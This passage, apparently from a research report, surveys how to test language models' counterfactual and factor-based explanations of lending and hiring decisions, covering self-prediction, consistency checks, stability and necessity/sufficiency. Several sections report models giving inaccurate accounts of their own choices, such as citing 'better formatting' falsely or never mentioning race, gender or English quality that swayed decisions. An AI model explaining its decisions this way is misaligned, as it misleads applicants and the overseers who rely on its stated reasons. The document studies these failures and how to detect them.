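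Difficulty computing distances may also have held back the models that don't reason at length. The researchers gave each model a house and four randomly chosen alternatives and asked which alternative was closest. The models that don't reason at length scored between 58% and 72%, compared with 25% for guessing. The two DeepSeek models scored 99% and nearly 100%, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. But o3's minimal counterfactuals were valid only 40% of the time on the same house data.

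Poor arithmetic would also produce a different kind of failure. A model that correctly predicted which records would get the other decision, but miscalculated how far away they were, would choose a valid counterfactual that was further away than necessary. Under the minimal prompt, the typical failure was an altered record that did not cross the boundary, so the model had mispredicted its own decision.

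This leaves self-prediction, which a model needs when it explains its own decisions but not when it works from a lender's written rules. In its reasoning about the houses, DeepSeek-R1 70B had relied on general facts, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. The researchers therefore wrote a prompt that made it predict its own answers, in six steps:

1. Propose an altered record.
2. Imagine seeing that record in a new conversation, and predict your answer.
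3. Check whether the predicted answer differs from the original decision.
4. If it does, move the record closer to the original. If it doesn't, move it further away.
5. Repeat this for at least five different records.
6. Choose the closest record that you predict would change the decision.

This procedure would work well if the predictions were correct. House size has only twenty possible values, so if the decision changes once as size increases, five correct yes-or-no predictions are enough to find the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. DeepSeek-R1 70B followed the steps and wrote explicit predictions, but its validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one case, it had valued a five-bedroom, 10,000-square-foot house above $1.5 million. It wrote that its internal model would likely put a house 500 square feet smaller below the threshold,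 and gave that change as its answer.

Mayne and colleagues report informally that many of these predictions were wrong, but they did not measure accuracy. They tried the six steps on one model and one task. The experiment shows that a reminder to self-predict was not enough for that model, but it does not show that language models cannot predict their own answers. They suspect that ordinary training does not reward a model for predicting its answers in other conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that training on exactly this kind of question helps.

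### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The film-review and inference experiments in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* seem to contradict these results. Its prompts also asked for minimal changes, yet the largest models usually reversed their own answers. It measured closeness as

closeness = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

and the largest Qwen model scored 0.78 on film reviews with the simple request, which means that it edited roughly a fifth of the text. This compares the altered review with the original, not with the smallest edit that would have worked, and the study states that it does not claim to find a true minimum. In the example in its prompts, the model turns a "dull, predictable" film that failed to engage the audience into an "engaging, enjoyable" and "pleasantly surprising" one. Perhaps replacing one of the three criticisms would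 have been enough. High closeness is compatible with a large overshoot, because a few strongly positive words can carry a review far past the boundary. A salary has no equivalent of such words, and the model has to choose a number.

In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that the trade-off can be reduced. They had four small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, write several counterfactuals for each text. They scored each counterfactual on whether it changed the model's answer (validity) and how little it changed the text, then trained each model to favor its highest-scoring counterfactual over its lowest-scoring one. Validity rose by 12.55% on average compared with a step-by-step prompt, and similarity to the original text rose by about 3%.

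For the smallest Gemma model on one of the two topic-sorting tasks, the familiar trade-off between validity and similarity depended on the training method. Training the model only to imitate its best attempts raised validity from 62% to 71% but lowered similarity from 0.69 to 0.65. Training it on preferences raised validity less, to 68%, but didn't reduce similarity. So the two goals need not conflict at the level where these models started. But about a third of the counterfactuals still failed, and similarity to the original, like closeness, doesn't measure how much of the change was unnecessary. The texts were also news-like sentences and Bible verses, not records of people.

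### Newer models

All seven models in the experiments by Mayne and colleagues have since been replaced by much stronger ones, and the records had only two to four factors, while a loan application may have dozens. The simple records probably made the models look more reliable than they would be on real applications, because extra factors create more ways to overshoot and make the closest alternative harder to find. The models' age has the opposite effect, making the results look worse than they would with current models. But general ability did not predict success among the seven. On income, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity under the minimal prompt, ahead of o3, and Gemma 2 27B did about as well as GPT-4.1.

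The closest thing to a repeat on 2026 models appears to be *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), which tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. In one task, the model has to edit a prompt as little as possible so that its answer changes, and is then re-run on the edited prompt. The score measures only validity, meaning whether the answer changes, so a model is not penalised for making a larger edit than necessary.

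Their overall score compares each model with a simple rule that ignores the individual case, such as always guessing "my answer will not change". A score of 0 means the model does no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 0.147. More capable models did not always rank higher, which agrees with the earlier finding.

An example from Zeng and colleagues shows how a strong model can misjudge the effect of a small change. In the problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs two pounds less than four times that, so together they weigh 623 pounds. The researchers added a remark that Alex's recorded weight in this dataset is 497 pounds, one less than the correct figure. When asked whether the remark would change their answer, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that they would ignore it, but GPT-5.5 switched to 622 in nine runs out of ten and Gemini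 in all ten. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction and was mostly right, switching in three runs. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate failure, so it does not indicate how often such errors occur.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give a reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the problem. They asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour in nine tests, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. When the models made the same prediction about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28. Larger models did not show detectably better knowledge of themselves in particular. The tests did not involve decisions about individuals, but a model that relies on general expectations would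 tend to guess that its decision boundary is where a typical model's might be. That guess would be accurate enough to suggest a doctorate at age 50, but not to choose between level 18 and level 19.

None of this shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the income task. A lender could repeat the experiment on its own model at little cost, since it takes only 1,920 short prompts for the decisions and another 1,920 for the explanations.

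### Checking a record with many factors

A complete dataset is impractical for a real application, because ten factors with twenty values each already give about ten trillion records. A checker can still test whether a particular counterfactual changes more than it needs to by moving the altered record back towards the original in steps and re-running the model at each step.

Suppose the explanation says that the decision for the 30-year-old with a high school diploma would change if she had a doctorate and were twenty years older, and the re-run confirms it. The checker first restores her age to 30 and keeps the doctorate. If the decision is still "above $50,000", the twenty years were unnecessary. The checker then tries education level 20, halfway between her diploma and the doctorate, and keeps halving the remaining range. This search finds the lowest sufficient level within three re-runs,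 provided that the decision changes only once between the diploma and the doctorate.

If a closer record also changes the decision, the original counterfactual was not minimal. The difference between the two distances is a lower bound on the excess distance, because the true minimum can be no farther away than the closer record. Failing to find a closer record doesn't prove that the original was minimal, because the search follows only one path and a smaller change may exist in a factor that the explanation left unchanged.

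The language model could run this search itself if it could submit records to a fresh copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of access, after finding that models overwhelmingly mispredict what they would have decided in a counterfactual case. If the copy got the same prompt and settings as the original decision, the six-step procedure could use the copy's actual decisions, and the model would not need to predict where its own decision boundary lies.

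The smallest change is not always the best one to tell an applicant about, because it lies right on the boundary, where Llama's decisions varied with the wording of the question. A slightly larger change is safer to promise, so a lender might add a small margin and tell the applicant both the lowest level at which the re-run succeeded and the level at which it kept succeeding.

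## Checking that the decision and the explanation hold steady

Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan, with the explanation that a higher salary would have changed the decision, and then approves her record when the salary is raised. If the model would also have approved the original record on a second try, her salary may have played no part in the decision. A counterfactual explanation therefore needs consistency, meaning that the decision and its explanation stay the same when someone resubmits, rewords or reorders the same case.

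### Repeating the case

The easiest check is to submit the unchanged record several times. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 three times each on 191 invented job applications that met some of the requirements and missed others. Each application got a score between 0 and 1, with a pass mark of 0.75. GPT-5.5's decision changed between runs for only 2 of the 191 applications, and Opus's changed for 5.

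At 0.75, however, the models rejected nearly all of these applications, so small changes in the score rarely changed the decision. When Gao and Jiang applied lower cutoffs of 0.590 and 0.575 to the same scores, the mixed cases rose to 15 and 14, or 7% to 8%. An employer whose cutoff is close to many applicants' scores should expect less stable decisions than the results at 0.75 suggest.

Overall statistics can hide this instability. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 screened the same 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. The two runs kept 493 and 509 records and performed about equally well, but they disagreed on 94. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning a language model that judged other models' answers moved the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes.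 Neither task involved decisions about people, but a bank's approval rate could also stay steady even if some applicants would get a different answer on a second run.

If the model refuses a given record with probability q, the chance that n independent runs all agree is

qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

For an applicant whom the model would approve one time in ten, three runs all agree 73% of the time, so three repeats would usually miss the inconsistency. Twenty runs all agree only 12% of the time. Repeats are still needed with the temperature set to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used that setting where they could in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, but two of the services they called added randomness they could not control.

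### Rewording the case and adding a control edit

A model may give the same decision each time a prompt is repeated but a different one when the prompt is reworded. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions, each about a patient. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed 14.1%, so the first figure by itself is weak evidence that the model relies on gender.

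The paraphrase is a control edit, a change that should not matter, and it lets the checker measure how often the decision changes anyway. In an invented example, a lender's model refuses an applicant, and its explanation is that a higher salary would have got her the loan. The checker submits her record with the higher salary 100 times, and the model approves it 60 times. The checker then submits the record 100 times with her real salary and only the reference number changed, and the model approves it 30 times. Only the difference, 30 approvals in 100, supports the explanation, because the model also approves 30 in 100 after an edit unrelated to salary.

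With 100 runs of each version, the 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) ≈ 0.13

so the salary probably accounts for between 17 and 43 approvals in 100. If the checker had made only ten runs of each version and seen 6 and 3 approvals, the margin would be 42 points and the salary might have no effect at all. The applicant still needs to know about the 60, since it's her chance of approval with the higher salary. "You would have been approved" promises her more than that.

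The control edit should be about as large as the edit it is compared with. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% to 60% of the text of medical cases and asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each patient could manage at home. The share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as they paraphrased more of the text. Comparing a new salary figure with a rewrite of the whole application would therefore make the salary look less important than it is.

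Repeating an unchanged prompt can't replace a control edit, because it doesn't reveal sensitivity to wording. Yang and colleagues re-examined a study of how gender and writing style affect medical triage. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the variation between repeats, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of a paraphrase. Similarly, on DiscrimEval, the set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, none of 14 changes to a person's race, gender or age affected two Llama models significantly more than a paraphrase did.

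Comparing an edit with a paraphrase can still detect a real effect. When the researchers swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, Llama 3.1 8B changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than when they only paraphrased the text. Smaller effects are harder to establish, partly because a paraphrase can slightly alter the meaning. If the change named in an explanation doesn't alter the decision measurably more often than the control edit does, the explanation is unproven but may still be true.

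Newer models may be less sensitive to wording, though the evidence is indirect. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In hiring, they also tried two paraphrases of the instructions, which changed the average gap between the ratings of Black and white applicants by 0.02 points or less on a five-point scale. Individual ratings could still have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out.

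Their first analysis of the reworded prompts suggested a large change of 0.32 points, but the Black and white names had been attached to different applications. The effect disappeared when both groups had the same applications. A checker who rewords a case should likewise submit the same records in both wordings. Borderline records deserve the most attention, since Mayne and colleagues found that rewording changed Llama's decisions only in a narrow band around the decision boundary.

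### Reordering the case

Order matters most when a model compares candidates with each other. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested this as part of a larger hiring audit, with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each job had one résumé that met every requirement, seven versions that lacked one to three required qualifications, and seven that added one to three preferred ones.

Four models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged the résumés in six ways: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés and a ranking of four. To allow for variation between calls, the researchers called each model 20 times per résumé at temperature zero.

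In choices between two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it was presented second, 58% more often for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek. When it was presented first, those two models picked it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, so a rate below half doesn't establish this on its own. In rankings of four résumés, the strongest did best when it was presented last.

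Vohra and Ravikiran found a small effect in the opposite direction: the candidate listed first of four gained 0.11 places on average. So no single correction will suit every model, and a checker has to run each comparison with the candidates in several orders. Otherwise an employer might tell a rejected candidate that experience with a certain tool would have put her ahead, when listing her second would also have put her ahead.

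These experiments reordered candidates, but a model usually assesses one loan applicant at a time. The equivalent check for a single applicant is to shuffle the fields in the record without changing their contents, then re-run the decision.

### Changing only the presentation

Two applicants with the same qualifications can submit very different resumes. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much this affects LLM screening. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they need, and invented six candidates for each, two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified.

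The researchers wrote each of the 102 candidates' résumés in five forms: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, prose polished by AI, and a version with the kind of damage caused by extracting text from a file with software. An automatic check removed 5 of the 510 résumés because their facts had changed. Each model scored every remaining résumé separately, and the candidate with the higher score in a pair won. The researchers then compared each pair's result on the original résumés with its result when both résumés were in another form, which gave 1,000 comparisons.

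| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Pairwise decisions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Of the language models in Chen and Xiao's audit, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at recognising the stronger candidate, yet it changed 29.6% of its matched pairwise decisions when only the presentation was different. A tie that becomes a narrow win counts as a change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends comparing such figures with repeated runs on unchanged inputs, which Chen and Xiao don't do, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with presentation. The audit shows that a screening model can behave this way, but the models it tested are small and old by late 2026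 standards, and the rate for a current model could be much lower.

Presentation can affect loan decisions too, and the model's explanation may not mention it. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejects a casually worded request for $73,937 to pay for a vacation, and its explanation lists the vacation as a significant red flag. It approves a formally worded request for the same amount and purpose, and the explanation given is that the applicant's financial strength outweighs that concern. The first applicant would conclude he should have asked for a different kind of loan. However, the formal version also mentions the applicant's family, so the two requests differ in more than style.

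A cleaner comparison in the same study varied only the quality of the English. Gemma 3 12B favored applications in flawless English by about 3.5 percentage points across 2,191 cases, and mentioned the language in 1% of them. The quality of the English would not change the outcome for most applicants, but the few whose outcome did depend on it would almost never find out from the model.

### Responding to real differences in qualifications

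The keyword matcher in the table changed only 4% of its decisions, mainly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the phrases it matches. But it identified the stronger candidate less than half the time. A model that rejected everyone would be perfectly consistent, so a checker also needs to know that the decision changes when something relevant does.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both requirements in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They generated résumés that met the requirements of 186 job advertisements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. They asked nine models to choose the better of two candidates or decline to choose. In a second test, the two candidates were equally qualified and differed only in wording and in signs of race or gender, so the right answer was to decline.

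When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-5 did so in 83% or 90% of pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 44% or 50%. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chose the better one at least 98% of the time. Most mistakes were refusals to choose between the candidates.

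A statement such as "with one more qualification, we would have preferred you" may be wrong, because the model that made the decision may not have responded to one more qualification. Models also sometimes choose between equal candidates. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly declined to choose between them 99% of the time, but Gemma 3 12B did so only 37% of the time. Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes gave untrue reasons for such choices, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A rejected candidate given that reason might work on her formatting even though it was about as good as the chosen candidate's.

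Roy and colleagues found that a model's scores can change with a candidate's qualifications even when its decisions don't. The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which removing required qualifications made the model shortlist the résumé less often, or lowered the résumé's average score.

| Model | Shortlisting, 1 removed | Shortlisting, 3 removed | Score, 1 removed | Score, 3 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
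| MiniMax-M3 | 7% | 36% | 86% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0% | 14% | 79% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |

For a software engineering job, MiniMax lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé omitted three required qualifications, but it shortlisted both versions every time. Someone who checked only the score would wrongly conclude that those qualifications decided the outcome. Some of the failures in the table may be reasonable disagreement, since human experts agreed with the intended order of the résumés in only about 80% of their judgements.

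### Repeating the explanation

Once the decision has proved steady, the checker can ask for the explanation several times. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asked models to name the three most important factors, repeated the question for the same input, and measured the share of the three positions that changed. If the first answer is "income, debt, employment" and the second is "debt, income, employment", two of the three positions have changed, although the factors are the same. A fixed list of factor names at least keeps "income" and "annual earnings" from counting as different factors.

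Explanations can vary like this even when no language model is involved. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on a scoring model's confident prediction that an applicant was a bad credit risk. The prediction stayed fixed, but the main factors changed between runs because SHAP estimates its scores from random samples. If a bank used a language model to put SHAP results into words, an applicant could receive two different explanations even if the language model made no mistakes.

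Two counterfactual explanations can both be true, since a higher salary and a higher balance may each be enough to get the loan. A checker should therefore re-run the decision on every altered record the model generates. If all of them are approved, the lender can tell the applicant about more than one option. If only some are approved, whether she gets a correct explanation depends on chance.

### Stability and monotonicity

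The checks so far hold the applicant's facts fixed. But her facts will change before she reapplies, and she will rarely match the proposed record exactly. Günther and colleagues define three properties that she is likely to take for granted, and illustrate them with the 32-year-old whose bank advises her to raise her balance from $4,000 to $14,000.

**Stability around the counterfactual** means that records close to the proposed one also get approved. The applicant relies on this when she assumes the advice will still hold at 34. Formally, there is a range for each factor, with the proposed value strictly inside it, such that every record whose values all fall within these ranges gets the loan.

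**Stability around the original record** means that the same change works for similar applicants. If it holds, other people in their early thirties with a similar salary and a balance below $5,000 would also get the loan by adding about $10,000. In symbols, for every record z close to the original record x,

f(z) = refuse and f(z + (x′ − x)) = approve

where x′ is the proposed record and f is the decision function.

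**Monotonicity** means that if a change is enough to get a favorable decision, a larger change in the same direction is also enough. If a balance of $14,000 is enough, $16,000 should be too. This is reasonable to expect only for factors where more is supposed to be better, since an employer, for example, might deliberately turn down an overqualified candidate.

The lender that requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000 illustrates the first two properties. For the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, a salary of $100,000 is just enough. That counterfactual is not stable, because with a dollar less she would be refused. A salary of $105,000 gives a total of $230,000. Her salary can then fall short by $2,000 and her balance by $500, and the total is still 103,000 + 5 × 24,500 = $225,500. Because of the same margin, a $30,000 raise also works for any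 applicant whose salary is within $2,000 of hers and whose balance is within $500.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how the decision function behaves, even if it is correct for the one record. Either kind is enough, but the stable region may be tiny. They therefore propose that the provider attach an explanation card stating in plain language how far the explanation holds.

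Their sample card is for a small decision tree trained on old German credit records. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 German marks. The advice holds if she saves more, whatever her housing situation, but only as long as she doesn't open a checking account, a condition few applicants would guess. A new job or another dependant could also change the decision.

A provider can read these limits off a decision tree, but has to estimate them for a language model by sampling. If the checker draws 300 random records from the claimed region and the model approves all of them, the checker can be 95% confident that the model would refuse no more than about 1% of records in that region. Checking monotonicity takes fewer runs, since the checker can raise one factor in steps and look for a refusal after the first approval.

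Language models may well fail this test sometimes. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, removing evidence of automated testing, a required skill for the software engineer, raised DeepSeek's score by an estimated 2 points out of 100. The audit gives no margin of error for this estimate, so the result is a reason to run the test but doesn't prove that the model is non-monotone.

### Comparing similar applicants

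A lender could give each applicant a steady explanation and still judge similar people by different standards. In *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, Popoola and Sheppard (2025) looked for this in credit decisions made by small neural networks that work on tables of numbers, not by language models. Using a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, they matched each person with the financially most similar person of the other gender who had the same credit outcome. They then compared the networks' decisions for the two people and how much each factor contributed to each decision.

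In the six models that Popoola and Sheppard used for comparison, between 68% and 92% of applicants got the same decision as their match but for different reasons. Three of the methods meant to make outcomes fairer had the highest shares, around 90%. When Popoola and Sheppard trained a network to keep the contributions similar as well, the share fell to 17%, with a modest loss of accuracy. Some of the differences in reasons may be legitimate, because the matched applicants were similar but not identical.

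The study compares contributions, not counterfactuals, and its percentages don't apply to language models. But a checker can run a similar test on a language model. If the model tells a man that $10,000 more in savings would have got him the loan, the checker adds $10,000 to the record of the most similar woman the model refused and re-runs the decision. This tests stability around the original record, using a real applicant's record as the neighbouring one.

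## Testing the factors a model names and those it leaves out

Many explanations name factors without giving an altered record. An applicant may learn only that the bank refused her "mainly because of your income and short work history." Testing this explanation requires first working out what it means. "Because of your income" can mean that a different income would have changed the decision, or that her income was enough for a refusal on its own. "Mainly" also means that no other factor mattered more.

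A counterfactual explanation also implies that a factor helps or hurts the applicant, and it can get this wrong. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) asked three small models whether each factor in a loan record makes repayment more or less likely, then used SHAP to estimate how each factor affected the models' predictions. All three models answered that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against a borrower, but in Gemma 2 9B's predictions high ratios appeared to count in the borrower's favor. The stated directions often matched the estimates, but a lender can't tell which ones don't match without testing them.

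### Necessity and sufficiency

Necessity is how often changing one factor, with the rest left alone, changes the decision. Sufficiency is how often keeping one factor, with the others removed, preserves it. For factor k over n runs,

necessity = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[fⱼ(x₋ₖ) ≠ y]

sufficiency = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[fⱼ(x₊ₖ) = y]

where y is the original decision, fⱼ is the decision function's answer on run j, x₋ₖ is the record with factor k changed, and x₊ₖ is the record with only factor k kept.

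The two rates can rank the same factors differently. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 10 points and refuses anyone who ends up below 8. A low income subtracts 2 points and a high income adds 4. A recent bankruptcy subtracts 3 points and a short work history subtracts 1, but the absence of either adds nothing. A missing field leaves the score unchanged. An applicant with a low income, a recent bankruptcy and a short work history ends up with 4 points, so the lender refuses.

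| Factor | Result if it alone changes | Necessity | Result if it alone remains | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low income | 10 points, approved | 1 | 8 points, approved | 0 |
| Recent bankruptcy | 7 points, refused | 0 | 7 points, refused | 1 |
| Short work history | 5 points, refused | 0 | 9 points, approved | 0 |

The lender could truthfully tell her that the bankruptcy was enough for a refusal. But she would probably take this to mean that she would have got the loan without the bankruptcy, which is false. Necessity is the relevant rate for someone who wants to know what would have changed the outcome. However, it can be zero for every factor if the record contains several separate grounds for refusal.

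Sufficiency scores can mislead when the decision is a refusal, because a language model may refuse any application in which nearly every field is blank. Every factor will then look sufficient. The checker should also submit a record with all the factors removed. If the model refuses that too, a high sufficiency score is little evidence that the factor itself led to the refusal.

### Choosing a financial advisor

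*Necessary or Sufficient?* compares models' explanations with both rates. Its main task is matching clients with financial advisors, using 100 invented client profiles with 18 factors each, such as age, income, financial goals and investible assets. The model reads one profile and descriptions of 13 advisors, recommends an advisor, and names, in order, the three factors that most influenced its choice.

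The researchers tested eight model settings: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at each of four levels of reasoning effort. To measure necessity, they replaced one factor with a very different value and asked for a recommendation three times. To measure sufficiency, they kept one factor, marked the other 17 as unknown, and again asked three times. They then correlated the order in which the model had named its three factors with the order of those factors' scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

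| Model setting | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.571 | 0.273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.265 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.4, low | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.353 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.462 | 0.373 |
| Average | 0.349 | 0.354 |

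If three factors have three different scores, swapping two adjacent factors in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.5. An average of about 0.35 is therefore worse than making one such swap every time. The prompt explained what the researchers meant by influence, telling the models to consider whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether that factor alone would determine it.

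The models also left out factors that mattered more than some of those they named. In 57.6% of responses, at least one unnamed factor had a higher necessity score than the weakest of the three named factors, and in 58.1% the same was true for sufficiency. On average, changing the first factor named changed the recommendation 73% of the time, compared with 70% for the strongest unnamed factor and 48% for the third factor named.

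Some of these omissions may be due to chance, because each score comes from only three runs and the comparison is between the highest of 15 scores and the lowest of three. The models still did much better than random choice. If no scores were tied, picking three of the 18 factors at random would identify the top three once in 816 attempts on average. Ties raise those odds, but probably not enough to explain a success rate of about 42%.

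The explanations did better in the study's second task, rating how risky a prompt is, where each prompt had only three or four risk factors. The correlations were 0.431 and 0.580, and 25.8% and 8.9% of responses left out stronger factors. A loan application with dozens of fields is more like the advisor task. However, that task involves a choice among 13 advisors, not a possible refusal, and a small change may switch a recommendation between two similar advisors more easily than it would reverse a loan decision.

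### Reasoning effort, fixed names and the size of the change

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. The share of responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 60%, 48% and 40% at the low, medium and high settings. The order of the named factors improved less steadily, and its correlation with necessity was lower at the high setting than at the medium.

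Choosing factors and ordering them seem to be separate abilities. Sonnet 5 ordered its factors better than Opus 4.6 but more often left out a factor with higher necessity (in 64% of responses, compared with 51%). A missing factor probably harms a refused applicant more than a wrong order does. *Necessary or Sufficient?* also tested having the models simulate counterfactual cases, or criticise and revise their explanations, but neither consistently improved agreement with necessity.

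A fixed list of factor names makes explanations much more repeatable. When models could use their own words, 93% of the positions in the top three changed between repeats of the same case, compared with 24% when they were given the 18 field names. Much of the difference is paraphrase, but with fixed names the checker also knows which field to change. The explanations can still be wrong, since a model can name the same wrong factor every time.

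Necessity depends on how much the checker changes the factor. For Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the first factor named had an average necessity of 0.615 when the researchers substituted a very different value and 0.531 when they substituted "unknown". In a separate comparison, the average was 0.573 with a very different value and 0.412 with a similar one.

The rule for choosing a very different value can also hide a factor's influence. On a scale from 1 to 10, the researchers replaced x with 11 − x, so a client who rated retirement planning at 1 moved to 10, but one who rated it at 5 moved only to 6. For the second client, retirement planning could score near zero even if a larger change would have altered the recommendation. A lender should therefore report the change along with the score, such as "raising income from $40,000 to $60,000 reversed the refusal in seven runs out of ten."

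### Right on average, wrong about one person

The models often misjudged individual cases, but they were good at naming the factors that matter in general. Across the 18 factors, the correlation between how often the models named a factor and its average necessity was 0.903. Financial goals, age and investible assets ranked high on both measures.

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models chose hotels. Attributes that a model mentioned more often tended to affect its choices more, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the stated reasons. Brand accounted for 2.0% of the influence, but one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

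A model that gave every refused applicant the reasons that usually matter would do well on these averages, but it would mislead anyone whose case was unusual. A bank that relied on the averages could therefore wrongly conclude that its model's explanations are sound.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four small or mid-sized models, each with and without reasoning, hundreds of choices between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. They estimated from these choices how much weight each model gave each attribute, then used the weights to predict new choices and the attribute behind each one.

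The predictions matched the models' choices 80% of the time, but the attribute a model named as most important matched the predicted one only 61% of the time. The models rarely named an absurd attribute. When the thickness of the border on a drug's label was one of the attributes, they named it in 0.2% of cases. The 61% partly reflects errors in the weights, which are estimates and sometimes predict the wrong choice. But it also suggests that the sensible reason a model gives for a decision is often not the main one.

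### Race and gender in realistic hiring prompts

The most serious omissions involve characteristics that shouldn't affect the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés from people in information technology and changed only the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

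With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates by race and gender were close to zero. They grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the prompt included details that an employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. When gaps appeared, they always favored Black and female candidates.

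The effect also depended on whether the model gave its reasoning before answering. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to give their reasoning first, then came back when the prompt also called for high selectivity. An employer whose model normally answers only yes or no can't learn how it treats candidates by testing it with a prompt that asks for reasoning.

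Karvonen and Marks then searched the stated reasoning for any mention of race or gender, both by keyword and with GPT-4o, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where Black and female candidates got interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés, and the reasoning never acknowledged either. Any small edit might have changed a few of those decisions, but chance can't easily explain such a large and consistent gap in interview rates.

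In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. Its explanations both included a background in government and the military and a résumé format that needed polish. It described Williams's skills as transferable and recommended an interview, but it concluded that the same background might keep Baker out of the top tier. If the employer told Baker that more private-sector experience would have got him an interview, that counterfactual might be valid, but it would leave out that the model accepted the same experience under Williams's name.

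Removing names doesn't necessarily hide race, because other details can suggest it. Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college or at a mostly white university of similar standing. Several open models favored the candidates from the Black colleges. The gap shrank when the researchers neutralized the patterns in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender, which suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

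### Average gaps and individual decisions

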